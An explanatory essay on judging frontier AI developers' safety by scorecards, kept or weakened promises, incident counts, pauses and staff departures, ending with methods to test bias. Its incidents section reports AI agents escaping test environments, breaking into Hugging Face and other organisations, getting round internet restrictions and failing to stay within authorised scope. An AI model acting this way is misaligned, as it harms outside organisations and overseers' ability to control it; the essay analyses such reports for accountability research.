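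Whether different weights would change the ranking depends on the scorecard. On AI Lab Watch in July 2025, Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put OpenAI ahead. But Google DeepMind beat Anthropic in planning, preventing AI systems from scheming, and preparing for extreme security, so a judge who cared only about those three would put Google DeepMind first. In SaferAI's December scores, OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in identifying risks and in analysing them. Those two dimensions together carry half the weight, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if they carried slightly more than 57%. Anthropic would stay first in the Index under most changes of weight, but a fairly small change could move it out of first place in SaferAI's ratings.

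### When a company says nothing

The ratings differ in how they treat a company that publishes nothing about a practice. SaferAI gives such a company a zero for that practice, and it leaves out companies without a safety framework. The Institute includes those companies and lets its reviewers decide how to grade them. In 2026 Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks despite having none, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

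Reviewers can disagree about how to interpret a lack of evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Employees may not have complained because they are content, or because they have no safe way to complain.

A company's silence about a good safety practice is still evidence that it lacks the practice, because companies that have one usually have reasons to mention it. The evidence is stronger when more of the companies that have the practice disclose it. Imagine 100 developers, 50 of which test their models for dangerous capabilities. If 80% of those 50 publish the fact, then 10 developers that test and 50 that don't are silent, so a silent developer has a 17% chance of testing. Now suppose that in another country only 30% publish it, because local customs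 or laws give them less reason to. Then 35 developers that test and 50 that don't are silent, and the chance rises to 41%. Scoring silence as zero would therefore be a much larger mistake in the second country.

Chinese and American developers are hard to compare mainly because their corporate cultures and regulations differ. When Z.ai and DeepSeek both failed in Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute warned that its indicators reward self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also had rules for advanced AI already, so companies there had less need to write their own.

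The Institute gave its 2026 reviewers a guide to Chinese rules that covers binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. It helps reviewers see that a Chinese company may already be legally required to do something that an American company would announce as its own policy. The guide can't show whether the company complies. It also helps less in comparing Chinese companies with each other, since Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same national laws. DeepSeek still scored 0.47, about half as much as each of the other two.

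Comparisons between countries are more reliable when the evidence doesn't depend on what companies disclose. Outsiders can run safety benchmarks on any company's model, and Alibaba did better on them than reviewers expected. It got a C- for current harms, above Meta's D-, even though it had not published a framework.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a scorecard designed to measure disclosure. This third edition, released in December 2025, awarded 13 companies up to 100 points, one for each indicator on which a company had disclosed enough. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

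Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked IBM first with 95 points, the highest score in any edition. Anthropic scored 46, ahead of Google, OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, shared last place with 14. Z.ai is missing because it did not respond to the researchers. For readers interested in safety, the results for individual subjects are more useful than the totals.

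| Developer | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Computing power | Average of 15 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| Google | 20% | 40% | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 0% | 38% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 22% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 44% | 33% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 11% | 29% |
| Mistral | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

OpenAI scores only a little higher than DeepSeek on average, but it discloses far more about risks and safeguards. DeepSeek discloses more about computing power.

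Each indicator is a fairly precise question, so people can answer it consistently. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time, while by chance they would have agreed a little more than half the time. Disagreement over measurement seems to be much less of a problem when graders only have to decide whether a company has disclosed something.

Even so, the researchers sometimes failed to find information that companies had published. For six companies that had not submitted reports, they searched for the information themselves and also used an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information on 13 indicators that the researchers had missed, and missed information on eight that they had found. It found the most additional information about use after release for Alibaba and Mistral. Companies could also dispute or add to their initial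 results, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points during this stage. In the previous edition, companies that received a direct request published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A grader who relies on a quick search will therefore miss some disclosures, and will sometimes wrongly assume that a company has nothing to disclose because it has published nothing.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Some of the decline did come from companies disclosing less. Meta, for example, did not release a technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford University (2025).

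Openness is different from safety and sometimes conflicts with it. In the transparency index, a company gets one point for releasing its model's weights and another for releasing its training code. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, wants companies to share information about risks and incidents but keep some capabilities research private. Companies can also earn points for reporting a model's water use and carbon emissions, which have little to do with whether the model could help someone build a weapon. In some cases, a company gets the point for saying it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

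Despite these differences, the index ranks Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the same order as AI Lab Watch did in July 2025, a rank correlation of 1.0. Careful companies may also tend to be open, or graders who depend on published evidence may be partly measuring openness when they mean to measure safety. Five companies are too few to decide between these explanations, but other results give reason for caution about inferring safety from openness. Amazon scored higher than OpenAI for transparency, but SaferAI gave Amazon's safety framework 18% and OpenAI's 33%. Google also scored higher than OpenAI for transparency, but its model was far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's in FAR.AI's 2026 tests.

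## What promises, incidents and pauses reveal about a developer

Scorecards mostly describe how a developer looks when it is graded. Many people instead judge a developer by its record: whether it kept its promises, how often its models have caused trouble, whether it has ever paused work for safety reasons, and why its staff resign. However, outsiders see only part of that record, and the developer decides much of what they see.

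### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. The study divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average was 16. The other five developers in the AI Safety Index never signed the commitments.

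OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so that gap is too small to show a real difference. The gap between OpenAI and Meta is better evidence of one.

A company's score can differ from the share of its promises that it kept. Companies got no credit for practices they had not made public, even though most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero for protecting model weights, and some may have kept quiet because details of their security would help thieves. The researchers were generous on other indicators. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

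Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, while those that signed that September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the earlier signers' existing business practices better. If so, a high score mostly reflects promises that were easy to keep, and keeping them is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 20 companies agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which takes very little effort, but eight of the 20 had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). When a company fails to keep an easy promise that outsiders can check, they have reason to doubt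 it will keep a harder one that it could break without anybody noticing.

Some promises are hard to check because of their wording. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. Many readers thought the computing power was for the new safety team OpenAI announced at the same time. A year later, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant safety work across the company. The four years don't end until July 2027, so a critic can say that OpenAI let people misunderstand the promise, but not yet that OpenAI has broken it.

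The date of an assessment matters too. OpenAI's first framework promised a public scorecard with a risk level for each category of danger. OpenAI published only an overall level when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, then gave the full breakdown in a system card that August. A grader would have recorded the promise as broken in June but as kept late in September.

### Weakened pause pledges

A pledge to pause matters most when a model is dangerous and competitors are close behind, which is also when the developer has the most to lose by keeping it. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on such pledges.

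Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release partly by arguing that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues did not find this provision in version 2.0.

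All three companies refer to their competitors, and their reasoning has some merit, since withholding a model protects few people if users can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model.

But rules like these can let risk rise without anyone breaking them. Suppose two developers may each release a model that is at most 10% riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns and each uses its full allowance, after five releases the risk is 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times what it was. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way.

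Anthropic also made its revision without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or governments, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance. Anthropic was entitled to do that because the promise was voluntary. Anyone who uses a voluntary pledge to predict a company's conduct therefore has to estimate both whether the company would keep the pledge and whether the pledge will still exist when it is needed.

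### Learning or retreating

A developer may change a commitment because it has learned something or because it wants more freedom. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised their frameworks during the study and found weaker wording in both, with no clear justification.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework covered AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

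Each change could be innocent. Google DeepMind may have decided that doubling was the wrong threshold, and xAI may have found that immediate notification was impractical. Either company may also have tightened its internal procedures while simplifying the public document. Outsiders can't tell, because neither company published a change log with its reasons. Anthropic removed a more important commitment but explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues take as proof that companies can explain such changes.

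A company that revises a threshold a few weeks before releasing a model that would have crossed it is more likely to be acting out of self-interest than one that does so years before any model comes close, when it has little to gain immediately. Public explanations for such changes should become more common, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

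A critic who counts only well-known retreats will judge Anthropic more harshly than companies that weakened their policies quietly. But the pledge is still gone, however candidly Anthropic explained the change, so someone estimating whether the company would pause alone should think it less likely than they would have in 2025.

Company leaders don't always hold their own firms to the standards they apply to others. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised firms for saying they would slow down or act responsibly only if others did, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI's own framework had included a similar condition since April 2025.

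### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from reports by Anadolu Agency in July and Reuters in September. "By" marks the latest possible date.

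| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were; OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days after the attack ended; 8 days until OpenAI was named |
| OpenAI: a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before September | Outside researchers, 4 September | Months |
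| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to four months |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | By early September 2026 | By early September | Anthropic, early September | Unclear |
| Meta: one case | By August 2026 | By 26 August | Meta, by 26 August | Months |

The table doesn't list every incident, so a developer missing from it may still have had some. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported a case months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

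In the Hugging Face incident, the date when OpenAI "knew" depends on which fact is meant. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

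OpenAI therefore disclosed the attack one day after identifying its agents, but almost eight weeks after the first warning. The company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its main failing over Hugging Face was being slow to notice and act on warnings, rather than being slow to admit responsibility once it knew.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. It said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents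 after Hugging Face breach*. That explanation is reasonable for harmless posts on an abandoned site, but it also shows that the public list of OpenAI's incidents depended on OpenAI's own opinion of what was worth reporting.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". On 16 September, OpenAI published six new cases of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that doesn't match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, along with a framework for reporting it. One case dated from October 2025. OpenAI had found at least two of the six on 25 May, 114 days before publication, and others on 9 July and 9 August, 69 and 38 days before.

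OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which will probably include the most serious ones. The two targets are still useful, because anyone can check whether OpenAI meets them if it gives the date it discovered each case.

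By December, the largest public count of incidents came from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued on 16 November, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, which distributes software packages, according to Inc. Russia. The state alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported.

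No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and pointed to the technical report it had published and the independent one it had commissioned. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. One company faces a suit and the other doesn't, which may reflect differences in their conduct, or just that the attack on Hugging Face was better known.

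### Why counting incidents misleads

A journalist could truthfully say that OpenAI had one major attack, six newly reported cases or at least 80 alleged incidents. A broader definition would change the number again. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many of those may have been trivial. Such totals are comparable between two companies only if both count the same kind of event.

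Even with one definition, a count combines four quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share disclosed

Exposure is how much opportunity a developer's models have to cause incidents, measured, for example, by the hours its agents run with access to real systems. The true incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The developer or someone else detects a share of these incidents, and the public hears about a share of those detected.

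Take two developers, A and B, that each had ten true incidents in a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 40% |
| Incidents detected | 8 | 4 |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 75% | 25% |
| Incidents reported | 6 | 1 |

A and B had the same number of incidents, but someone who compared the reports would think that A was six times as dangerous. B is actually in a worse position, because it doesn't know about six of its ten incidents and so can't fix whatever caused them.

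Chance can make B look even better. Each of its ten incidents has a 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% probability of becoming public. If the incidents are independent, the probability that none becomes public is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. B would therefore have no public incidents in roughly one year out of three, while A would have none about once in 10,000 years.

Accounting for how long the agents ran can change the comparison again. If A's agents ran for a million hours and B's for 250,000, A had ten incidents per million hours and B had 40. A large developer that runs many agents can have more incidents than a small one even if its agents are much safer.

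These quantities also change over time. OpenAI said after July that it had improved its monitoring, which should raise the share of incidents it detects, and its September framework should raise the share it discloses. If OpenAI reports twice as many incidents next year, its models may be behaving worse, or it may be finding and publishing more of what happens. A scandal at one developer can also lead competitors to find or disclose more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, perhaps because it led them to search their own logs or made staying silent riskier.

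Detection and disclosure also depend on who was affected. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so the incident would have become public even if OpenAI had never looked. On 19 July OpenAI's agents also got into some of the company's internal systems, a breach that no outside victim could have reported. The law may not require developers to report such incidents either, because The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

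An inspector can estimate the share of incidents a developer detects by staging some and counting how many the monitors catch. Alternatively, outsiders can look for incidents independently and then check the developer's records. If they found ten and the developer already knew about eight, its detection rate would be roughly 80%, provided that the ten were no easier to notice than the rest. Outsiders found both of the OpenAI incidents in the table. OpenAI had detected the wiki episode but did not detect the attack on Hugging Face until later. Two cases are far too few to estimate a percentage, but outside investigators could compile a longer list.

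Controlled tests avoid much of the problem, because the tester gives every model the same exposure and watches every run. Outside such tests, the details of incidents are more informative than their number. The staff's decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is evidence about how OpenAI handled warnings at the time, however many incidents the company had that year. A fair comparison would require knowing how Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind handled similar alarms, and their alarms become public much less often.

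### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in August and September 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's second pause, and Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | What came before it | What followed |
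|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The attack on Hugging Face | It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations (announced 31 August) | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | It disclosed a fourth case in early September |
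| OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models (by 25 September) | An agent in training got round internet restrictions on 20 September | It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November |

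Admirers see caution in these decisions, because stopping delays a developer's work and costs it money, and a developer that cared only about winning would have carried on. Critics reply that a company with its models under control would not have needed to pause, and that two pauses in about five weeks show that OpenAI's control was poor.

Both can be right, because a pause suggests that the danger was greater than outsiders had thought and that the company was more willing to stop than they had expected. A customer deciding whether to use GPT-6.1 Astra would care mainly that the model failed to stay within its limits. A regulator deciding how far to trust OpenAI with the next model would also care that the company withheld this one.

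A developer that has never announced a pause is hard to judge for the same reason. It may have had no serious problem, failed to notice one, noticed one and carried on, or paused without announcing it. Counting each pause against a developer would penalise those that check for problems and stop, while giving credit for each pause would reward those that repeatedly get into trouble.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate caution from mere damage control.

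- **Who found the problem.** OpenAI's August pause came after another company had been attacked. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the public could use the model, which is better evidence of caution.
- **What stopping cost.** A two-week pause in part of a company's training is a small sacrifice next to a cancelled release. But GPT-6.2 Astra arrived within two months of the planned date for GPT-6.1, so even the cancellation may have cost OpenAI little if it was already working on the successor.
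- **The conditions for restarting.** A developer could name a test in advance and resume only after its models had passed. OpenAI's condition was its own confidence in additional safeguards, which outsiders cannot measure.
- **How later models behave.** If GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within its authorised scope on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI would have some evidence that it had fixed the problem. The evidence would be stronger if somebody independent ran the tests.

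OpenAI has taken a step towards such checks by giving four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems in a pilot programme, according to Inc. Russia. But Apollo Research can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. An evaluator under those terms could confirm that a particular pause took place and that particular safeguards changed, but might not be able to find a problem that OpenAI had left out of the agreement.

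Anthropic should have fewer incidents if it uses fewer risky training environments and runs fewer cyber evaluations, but partly because its models have less opportunity to cause one. In the reporting formula, exposure falls while the true rate may stay the same. Halting external evaluations could also leave outsiders with less information about how the models behave, even if Anthropic did it only to protect other organisations from another accident.

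Developers can also gain from announcing a pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of the two companies separately called for tighter rules and cited their own decisions to hold back models. The pauses may still be sincere, but companies now have a reason to publicise them, so outsiders should ask what stopped, for how long, and what the company kept running.

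### Staff departures

When a safety researcher resigns publicly, readers often take it as a judgment on the employer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. Financial Express reported that several other former employees of AI companies then spoke about their own resignations and fears.

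A resignation over AI risk can be alarming, because someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up a well-paid job. But a company that attracts people who fear AI will lose some of them to those fears, and a careless company might have no such staff to lose, so the resignation can also be read as reassuring. Anthropic has long recruited from circles where this worry is common, so a resignation there is somewhat less surprising than the same resignation at a company that rarely discusses extinction.

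Coxon's warning also concerned the whole industry. It may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it does little to show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Meta. If a former employee said that managers had ignored a particular failed test, that would be evidence about one company, and colleagues or documents could support or contradict it.

The public hears about only some departures, as with incidents, and the rules for departing staff affect how many. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers forbade former employees to disparage the company. It then removed the clause and released most of those who had signed it. So silence from people who left before then was weak evidence that they were satisfied, and a rise in criticism afterwards could have come from the new freedom to speak. By May 2025, Anthropic had committed in its framework not to impose non-disparagement terms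 that could stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

A former employee's financial interests also affect how much weight their criticism deserves. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, so he will not profit personally if Anthropic's value rises. The pledge makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence about whether his forecast is right or whether Anthropic's safeguards are better or worse than a competitor's.

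## How to test an intuition about a developer against evidence

An engineer who followed the news in 2026 might feel sure that developer A is more dangerous than developer B. She has read about a break-in by A's agents and about A's pauses, and several of her friends work at B. She could be right, but she couldn't yet say what would prove her wrong. To test her intuition, she has to turn it into claims that evidence could contradict and, before looking at the evidence, decide how she will judge it.

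### From a feeling to claims that can fail

The procedure has six steps:

1. State which risk is meant, and over what period.
2. Split the intuition into claims that somebody could check.
3. For each claim, fix the source, the measure and the result that would count for or against it.
4. Gather the same evidence about both companies.
5. Score each claim separately.
6. Combine the scores.

"Dangerous" could refer to any of the harms in a risk profile. Suppose the engineer chooses the chance that somebody will use a developer's public models for a serious cyberattack during 2027. This leaves out the break-in that alarmed her, because A's agents carried it out by themselves during a test. If she cares about that risk too, she needs a second comparison with its own claims.

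For the cyberattack risk, she writes down four claims.

| Claim | Evidence, fixed in advance | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A's public model is better at hacking | The same ten simulated networks, with the same computing budget | A's model breaks into at least two more than B's |
| A's safeguards are easier to break | FAR.AI's leaderboard, for models released within three months of each other | A jailbreak of A's model costs less than half as much |
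| A lets more strangers use its model's hacking abilities | Both companies' access rules on the same day | A asks for less proof of identity or purpose |
| A is slower to act on warnings | Dated accounts of at least three cases at each company | A's typical delay is at least twice B's |

The opposite result would count against a claim, and anything in between would count as no difference.

A researcher who suspects that company A is riskier than company B chooses her measures before looking at the evidence, because otherwise she could pick the ones that support her suspicion. Suppose there are four independent ways to measure a claim, each equally likely to favour either company. The chance that at least one makes A look worse is 15 in 16. If she sends her criteria to a colleague before she starts, she can't quietly change them later.

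Step 4 is easy to get wrong without noticing. If she spends three hours reading about A and 20 minutes reading about B, she will find more faults at A even if the companies are identical. She should spend the same amount of time on each and use the same search terms and kinds of source.

### Swapping the names

A quick way to check a single judgement is to swap the developers' names. If developer A publishes a system card two weeks late and an engineer calls that reckless, she can ask herself whether she would have said the same of developer B. This takes a few seconds, but she is judging her own fairness and may overestimate it.

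A team can test whether a developer's name affects its judgments by running an experiment. They take one passage, such as a promise of outside audits, print developer A's name on half the copies and developer B's on the rest, and give each colleague one copy to score. The passage is otherwise identical, so if the average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the name affected them. Geoffrey Cohen used this design with a welfare policy, telling some people that one party supported it and others that the other party did.

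In the early 1980s, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers by authors at prestigious institutions to the journals that had already published them. They replaced the authors with invented people at invented institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors and reviewers spotted three of the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

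Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, so their result doesn't establish that the famous names had got the papers accepted. Peer review is erratic. When a large machine-learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results suggested that only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. Some of the eight rejections would probably have happened under the original names too. A swap therefore needs both the original and the altered version, and enough readers to average out their ordinary disagreements.

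Swapping also works only when the two companies' situations are alike. If A has broken the same promise twice and B never has, the engineer has a reason to read the same sentence differently.

### Hiding the names

The most useful trial of hiding authors' names comes from a computer science conference, and one of its results concerns companies. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the conference's reviewers into two groups. One group could see each paper's authors and where they worked, and the other couldn't. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few received only three reviews.

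The researchers used the scores of the reviewers who couldn't see names to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors more than quality explained. The odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities, and 2.10 times as high for papers from four top companies (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook).

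Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a paper of a given quality has a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation, which is odds of 1/3. If one of its authors works at a top company, the odds rise to 1/3 × 2.10 = 0.70, which is a chance of 41%. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that the company name had the same effect as an improvement of 0.92 standard deviations in the paper's quality. The multiplier of 2.10 is a rough estimate, since only 90 papers had an author at a top company, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.4.

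Two of the three researchers worked at Google, which makes their finding that Google got an unearned advantage easier to believe. But reviewers had some choice over which papers they read. Those who saw names may have picked papers by people whose earlier work they knew, and their enthusiasm may partly reflect that knowledge.

The reviewers in this trial favoured prestige, and most of them had no reason to feel loyal to the companies concerned. Hiding AI developers' names from the people who grade them might therefore reduce bias from prestige more than bias from loyalty. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (2017), a comparison of computer science conferences, is more relevant to loyalty. It found that conferences that show reviewers the authors' names tend to include fewer papers by newcomers, possibly because established members favour each other. The conferences may also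 have differed in other ways, since their review policies weren't assigned at random.

Other trials found smaller or less clear effects. Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 economics papers found that blinding made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. However, blinded and unblinded reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers are inconsistent in either case. According to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), hiding names reduced the advantage of prestige less than the researchers had hoped, and it made reviewers disagree more. That disagreement may be healthy, because a famous name can itself lead the reviewers who see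 it to agree.

The engineer could ask a colleague to hide the developers' identities by removing the names of every company, product and executive from two safety frameworks. Anyone who knows the field would still recognise the developers, because only one company has a "Responsible Scaling Policy" and only one grades its models "High" and "Critical". Writing style alone can also identify an author. By the time of the 2017 experiment, software could already identify who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and about 80% when the author had published at least 100 papers.

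A better method is to have the colleague restate each commitment in a plain table, using the same wording for both companies, such as "outside review once a year, of procedures only". After scoring, the engineer guesses which company is which. If she is right much more often than chance, the blinding failed and gives no reason to trust her scores more.

Hiding the companies' names also hides their track records, so she can score the documents blind, write down the scores, and only then check whether each company has kept its earlier promises.

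### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston compared two instructions for people judging evidence on a subject they felt strongly about. One group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Another was told only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, both when people judged new evidence on a social issue and when they tested an impression of somebody's personality. This is probably because people who want to be fair usually think they already are, while a specific question gives them a check to carry out.

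The engineer could use it on a report that A's model had attacked an outside system in a test, by asking whether she would have accepted the test's method if B's model had done worst. If she would have complained about faulty prompts in that case, she should examine the prompts now.

Later results are less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared considering the opposite with teaching people about bias and telling them about social norms. The researchers committed to their method before collecting data. None of the three techniques significantly reduced people's tendency to rate evidence they agreed with more highly. Telling people about social norms did make them less likely to choose only information that suited them, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite did.

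Among 1,221 British public managers and employees, the technique reduced a different error called *anchoring*, the habit of staying too close to a number one has already seen. An engineer who has read that A scored 34% on a scorecard might anchor on that figure when she estimates something else about A. The technique could help her make a better estimate, though she shouldn't count on it to remove a dislike of A.

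Considering the opposite can backfire when people try to list too many reasons. In a 2002 study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were weak. So two or three good reasons why company B might be the more dangerous one are enough.

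### Stating the other side's case

A harder exercise is to argue for the opposing view so well that people who hold it accept the argument as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this in 2011, which he called an ideological Turing test. Someone writes answers as if they held the opposing view, and judges who do hold it try to tell those answers from genuine ones.

The engineer could write a page on why a thoughtful person might consider A the safer company and show it to someone who works there. He may tell her that she has left out A's main reason for a decision, for instance that A delayed a system card because an outside tester needed more time. Her friends at B were unlikely to tell her that.

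Passing the test shows that she understands the argument, but it doesn't show whether her verdict is accurate. She could repeat A's case perfectly and still be right to reject it. The test also requires the other side's approval, so a stubborn defender of A could reject any version that mentions an embarrassing fact. She should ask for corrections to her account of the argument and check the facts in other sources.

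### Separate assessments before a verdict

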